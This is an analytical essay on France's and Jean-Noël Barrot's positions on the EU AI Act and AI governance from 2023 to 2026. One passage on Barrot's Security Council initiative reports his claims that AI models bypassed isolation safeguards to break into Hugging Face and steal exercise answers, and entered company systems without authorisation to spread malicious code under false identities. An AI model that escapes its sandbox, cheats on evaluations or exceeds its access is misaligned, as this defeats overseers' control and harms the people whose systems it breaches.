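Barrot reserved judgement on the deal. Akkoc (2023), in *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law*, quotes him as saying that France would "carefully analyse the compromise" and ensure that it "preserves Europe's capacity to develop its own artificial intelligence technologies". An interviewer in IRIS's *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe’s catch-up?* (2023) later said he had declared that the agreement would preserve that capacity. In the earlier quotation, Barrot set this as a condition and did not say whether the deal met it.

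Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, had no such reservations and called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" (Breton, 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*).

Barrot had wanted time to study the compromise, but Macron criticised the new rules in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after the deal. "I think it's not a good idea", he said, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. He warned that Europe might regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent" and said that Britain would not have the same restrictions. He added that the EU would have to revisit the rules if it lost leading companies because of them.

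### France's holdout until February 2024

The deal still needed the member states' approval. Over the following weeks, France and Germany pressed for looser requirements, especially for the most powerful models. Germany announced on 30 January 2024 that it would support the text, which left France as the last holdout. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February.

Foo, reporting for Reuters, wrote that France had secured "strict conditions" on business secrets and on the administrative burden for high-risk systems. The concessions look more modest in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, which reports that France obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. France accepted essentially the text it had resisted. A source told the agency that there were few last-minute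 changes and that the definition of models with systemic risk remained the same. Updating the threshold could still matter, because a fixed number would cover more and more models as computation became cheaper.

The economy ministry said that the French position had become favourable "because we have been heard". Barrot shares responsibility for the French position during the December talks, but neither this statement nor the later decision to accept the deal was his. He had stopped being digital minister on 11 January and held no government post on 2 February. Le Maire's ministry was responsible for digital affairs, and Marina Ferrari became secretary of state for digital affairs on 8 February, the day Barrot took over European affairs.

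Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February, after the ambassadors' vote but before Parliament's, Mistral and Microsoft announced a strategic partnership. Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal* reports an outcry in the European Parliament and concern among French deputies about sovereignty and competition in cloud computing. Mistral would sell a closed model, whose parameters it did not publish, with one of the American companies European models were supposed to rival.

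At a committee hearing on 13 March, the conservative deputy Maxime Minot told Ferrari, citing press reports, that France had used all its weight to weaken the deal in December and then tried to build a blocking minority. He said it had done so to protect Mistral and on the advice of one of her predecessors. The stated aim had been to help open-source models and European champions emerge, but Minot said Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft for weeks. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2024), he called Mistral's stance a "posture mensongère" (a false pose) and asked Ferrari to explain the exact nature of the company's public funding.

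Minot assumed that Ferrari had learned of the partnership at the same time as the deputies. If so, Mistral may have misled the government, but the government did not knowingly help a company that was about to partner with Microsoft. Minot's charge about open source is strongest for the new closed model, which could not benefit from the relief in the Act.

Whether the partnership undercut the case for sovereignty depends on what Europe wanted to control. Mistral remained a French company that trained its own models, so Europe still had a developer of its own. But a European customer who used those models through Microsoft's cloud would still depend on Microsoft. Barrot had complained of this kind of lock-in in May 2023. In 2026, O told the Assemblée nationale that whoever controls the infrastructure for AI becomes a "gatekeeper".

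Ferrari had already given the government's view in an answer to Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's party, which the Assemblée nationale published on 6 March. She said that Mistral had combined open-source and commercial products from the beginning, and that the partnership was good news for French and European industry. France had no technology giants able to finance such work, she said, so it should be glad that a very young company could reach an agreement with Microsoft. She expected Mistral's many distribution channels to make the market less concentrated and to benefit the French language. She did not address the dependence of Mistral's customers on an American cloud.

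## Barrot as foreign minister and France's position from 2025 to December 2026

Barrot took over European affairs in February 2024 and has been foreign minister since September of that year. Other ministers now handle AI policy, and he has made few statements on it himself. The two most substantial are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 he defended France's resistance to parts of the AI Act, and in October 2026 he wrote that the international effort to regulate AI was irreversible.

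### Barrot's defence of French conduct

In late January 2025, Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, accused France of secretly lobbying over the Act in 2023. He addressed Élisabeth Borne, the prime minister at the time of the alleged lobbying, but Barrot answered. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*, Barrot said that France wanted to be at the forefront of AI because its future depended on it, and because those who design and make tools always have more influence on their use than those who regulate them.

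He then gave two reasons why France had opposed "certain provisions". He said these provisions had compromised the ability of France and Europe to have their own tools, and would have condemned both to depend for years on American and Chinese ones. He also said they had let the European institutions take over questions of national security, which belong to the member states.

The first reason is his 2023 argument for AI sovereignty, now applied directly to the Act. He did not name the provisions or say whether the final text still had this effect. In December 2023 he had promised to check that the compromise preserved Europe's capacity to develop AI, but he did not report the result here.

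His remark about tools is a good argument for having developers in Europe, but it does little to justify leaving them unregulated. If designers have the most influence over how people use a tool, a law that binds only the users leaves out the most important group. Parliament had used much the same argument to defend its duties for foundation models.

### The Disclose investigation and the national security exemption

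Bernalicis based his question on an investigation by Disclose, a French non-profit news outlet. By his account, France had worked in 2023 to allow real-time biometric recognition in public places whenever a state considered national security at stake, including to keep public order. He quoted a letter in which the French government's secretariat for European affairs called it "very important" to preserve the possibility of searching for people by objective criteria expressing a religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge or an accessory. A source had told Disclose that no other country asked to exclude law enforcement from the regulation altogether.

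Barrot did not dispute any of this. He said France had asked for derogations, as it always does when the Commission acts in areas that belong to the member states, and he cited subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where national action is not enough. He did not mention the letter's criteria.

Subsidiarity governs areas where the EU and its members share powers, so it is not really the relevant principle. Barrot had a stronger legal argument in Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2 of the Act follows this division by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. None of the Act's bans applies to these systems, so the Act does not stop an intelligence service from using AI to infer people's religion or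 politics from their faces.

The rules for the police are different. Article 5 bans them from using real-time biometric identification in public places except to:

- find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and national law must allow the practice. According to a recital, the Act covers a national security system once someone uses it for law enforcement or public security.

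France therefore did not get the complete exclusion of law enforcement that Disclose's source described, and Bernalicis overstated the result when he treated public order as part of the exemption. His worry about the boundary is fair, though, because the Act does not define national security, so a government first decides whether monitoring a violent protest movement counts as intelligence work or policing. That decision is not final, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The exemption also gives French services no new powers, which would have to come from French law.

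Bernalicis said the government had assured deputies in 2023 that it did not want biometric recognition while asking the Council to permit it. He also said France was prepared to leave to the state certain uses that the EU had banned as unacceptable. Barrot called out "Non!" to the second charge, but the exemption does leave those uses to the state where national security is the only purpose. He could have defended the exemption by arguing that the decision belongs to the state. To answer the first charge, he would have had to explain what France wanted biometric recognition for.

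### France's requests on the Act

A week before Barrot's answer became public, France had asked the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold, the rule it liked least. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a French government document of 20 January. The document asked the Commission to update the threshold, along with its criteria and indicators, before the duties for model providers took effect on 2 August. The Commission had promised regular updates when France accepted the Act in February 2024, and France was asking it to keep that promise. A higher threshold would have freed mid-sized developers while still covering the largest American models, but the Commission kept it at 10^25 operations.

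The document also called for a "legislative pause" during the Commission's term, with guidelines to help companies comply with existing law. Yet it proposed extending the Digital Markets Act to the whole AI value chain. This combination would have spared European companies new laws while placing new obligations mainly on American ones. Bertuzzi and Comte found the wording on copyright cautious, which they attributed to a split between the culture ministry, which sided with rights holders, and the economy ministry, which sided with start-ups such as Mistral. In 2023, Barrot had wanted both payment for authors and European models, and his government still had not decided how to combine them.

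At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The next day the Commission proposed a longer delay, which would move some of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

This request fits poorly with France's 2023 position that the law should regulate uses, not models. Two years later, the duties for models were in force, and France was asking for more time before the rules on uses applied. It had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. But the request suggests that the distinction between uses and technology mattered less to France than the burden on European companies.

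### Mistral's standing under the Act

Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, even though Mensch had joined other European executives earlier that month in asking the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. Mistral accepted all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last concerns only models with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code.

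Whether its newer models pass the systemic-risk threshold is unclear. Mistral Large 3, which the company released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. For a model of this kind, only the active parameters count in the usual estimate of training computation:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens

The model would therefore have reached the threshold with about 41 trillion training tokens. Mistral did not publish its figure, but other developers have reported using nearly that many. If the model is above the threshold, the heavier duties for systemic risk apply to it.

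### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Macron and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led it, and Barrot did not have a leading role.

The French organisers widened the agenda beyond safety to investment, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in France, most of it private, and promised simpler rules. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

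Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the security risks of rapidly improving systems. His criticism is largely justified because the participants achieved little on safety, the subject for which Britain had started the series of summits, though a government may reasonably think that an AI summit should cover more than catastrophe. France returned to safety in 2026, after two events made dependence and safety more concrete concerns.

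### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. President Donald Trump, citing national security, had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from them. The National (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users. According to SecurityWeek, the company did not believe that the government's security concern warranted the step.

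The order was aimed at Europeans, as French politicians said, but Americans lost access too. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, came closest to acknowledging this when he told deputies that Trump had led companies everywhere, including American ones, to do without the model. He expected Washington to adjust the decision within days, but how long the cut lasted is unclear. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* records his answer to Xavier Albertini, a centre-right deputy who had asked what sovereign alternatives France would have the next time a foreign power cut off access.

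Lescure replied that the government would invest more in sovereign AI. He also said that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American software company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French one. He wanted regulation to follow a "third way" between the Wild West and disorderly rules, protecting the most vulnerable and letting a sovereign industry grow.

Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, compared the situation to a nuclear deterrent that depended on a decision by Trump. He said France had decided in 1958 to build its own bomb and had succeeded after fifteen years of heavy investment. Lescure called the comparison relevant and announced another 650 million euros for the state investment plan France 2030, to be spent on research, infrastructure and companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*.

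The comparison holds for defence and other critical services, where an adequate French model that nobody can switch off may be worth more than a better American one. It is weaker for the rest of the economy, because a deterrent can work without matching the American arsenal, but a company using a second-rate model may lose business to competitors with a better one.

Barrot's argument from dependence had lacked an example in 2023. Now the American government had provided one by deciding, against Anthropic's wishes, who could use the models the company had built. This complicates his claim that those who build tools have more influence than those who regulate them. The government could do this because Anthropic was in its jurisdiction, so a state may want developers at home in order to regulate them.

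The episode does not show that the AI Act was to blame for Europe's dependence, and neither Midy nor Lescure claimed that in these exchanges. They asked for money and infrastructure. Openly released models are also a cheaper form of protection than a national champion, because a company that runs one on its own servers keeps it whatever a foreign government later decides. This applies to models from any country, but the company would still need someone to keep releasing good ones.

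The same week, Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported a joint appeal by the two governments. Yet The National expected European leaders to lobby Washington at the G7 summit in Evian to treat Europe as a trusted partner for access to American models. At the summit, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, according to Newsday (2026). France was thus trying to replace American models, secure access to them and regulate them at once. These aims are compatible, but each makes the others less urgent.

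### Barrot at the Security Council

Barrot's most important intervention on AI since he left the digital ministry came on 23 September 2026, during France's presidency of the United Nations Security Council. He summoned Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to speak to the Council, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing models.

He explained why in an essay for the journal *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that in July, OpenAI models had bypassed the protections meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. He added that versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without authorisation and tried to spread malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that models can act outside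 the framework their designers intended, and that they pose a very real threat when they do. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every incident.

These examples are hard to reconcile with France's position in November 2023 that the risks of AI come from its applications and not from the technology. By Barrot's account, nobody had asked the models to break into anything. The developer is best able to prevent such behaviour, through testing, secure isolation and incident reporting, and the AI Act now requires much of this for models with systemic risk. Barrot had complained in June 2023 that Parliament's rules applied regardless of a model's final use, but a model that escapes during a test does not yet have a final use.

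He has not said that he changed his mind about the Act, and he may not have. Someone can want international rules for the most powerful models, most of them American, and still think that Parliament's text would have put too heavy a burden on small European companies. But that concern supports a threshold for stricter rules, and France had opposed having two tiers.

Barrot faced opposition from the United States, which has a veto on the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Barrot wrote that the meeting was only a first stage and that regulation would take time.

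China also has a veto. Barrot plans to visit Beijing in mid-December, according to Intelligence Online's *IA : Jean-Noël Barrot envisage une visite à Pékin mi-décembre* (2026), which lists the trip under AI. His previous visit, in March 2025, was mainly about trade tensions. He does not appear to have said publicly what he will propose on AI.

### The Paris calls of November and December 2026

Macron brought together governments and AI companies on 9 November 2026 to agree on a Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced ("frontier") models and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. The developers also committed to having ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), refers to "strict compliance with rigorous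 safety standards" throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities.

The Paris Call is more demanding than France's three-country proposal of 2023, but it also has no sanctions. Its request for independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

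Three weeks later Macron hosted a meeting on industry, which produced a second document, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where the risks of dependency were greatest.

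Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens agreed to work together. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, will develop European computing capacity. Mistral will also build models for vehicle design with BMW and Siemens. The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, though this is best read as an ambition.

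On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory committed to open science. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says the laboratory will look beyond large language models and do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. EFAI is to start with more than 1 billion euros. Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time (computation on AI chips) a year.

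That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a modern chip in training, the yearly total is

10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

or about fourteen times the systemic-risk threshold. EFAI could therefore train a model that the Act presumes to be risky, although it would have to concentrate its computing time to do so. The Act exempts models that serve only scientific research, but a laboratory that wants start-ups to build on its work may not stay within that exemption for long.

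The plan is small compared with the largest American data centres, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips. It also leaves part of the dependence in place. Albertini had told deputies in June that sovereignty meant mastering the whole chain, from talent and electricity to computers, chips and models. EFAI's founding private partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD.
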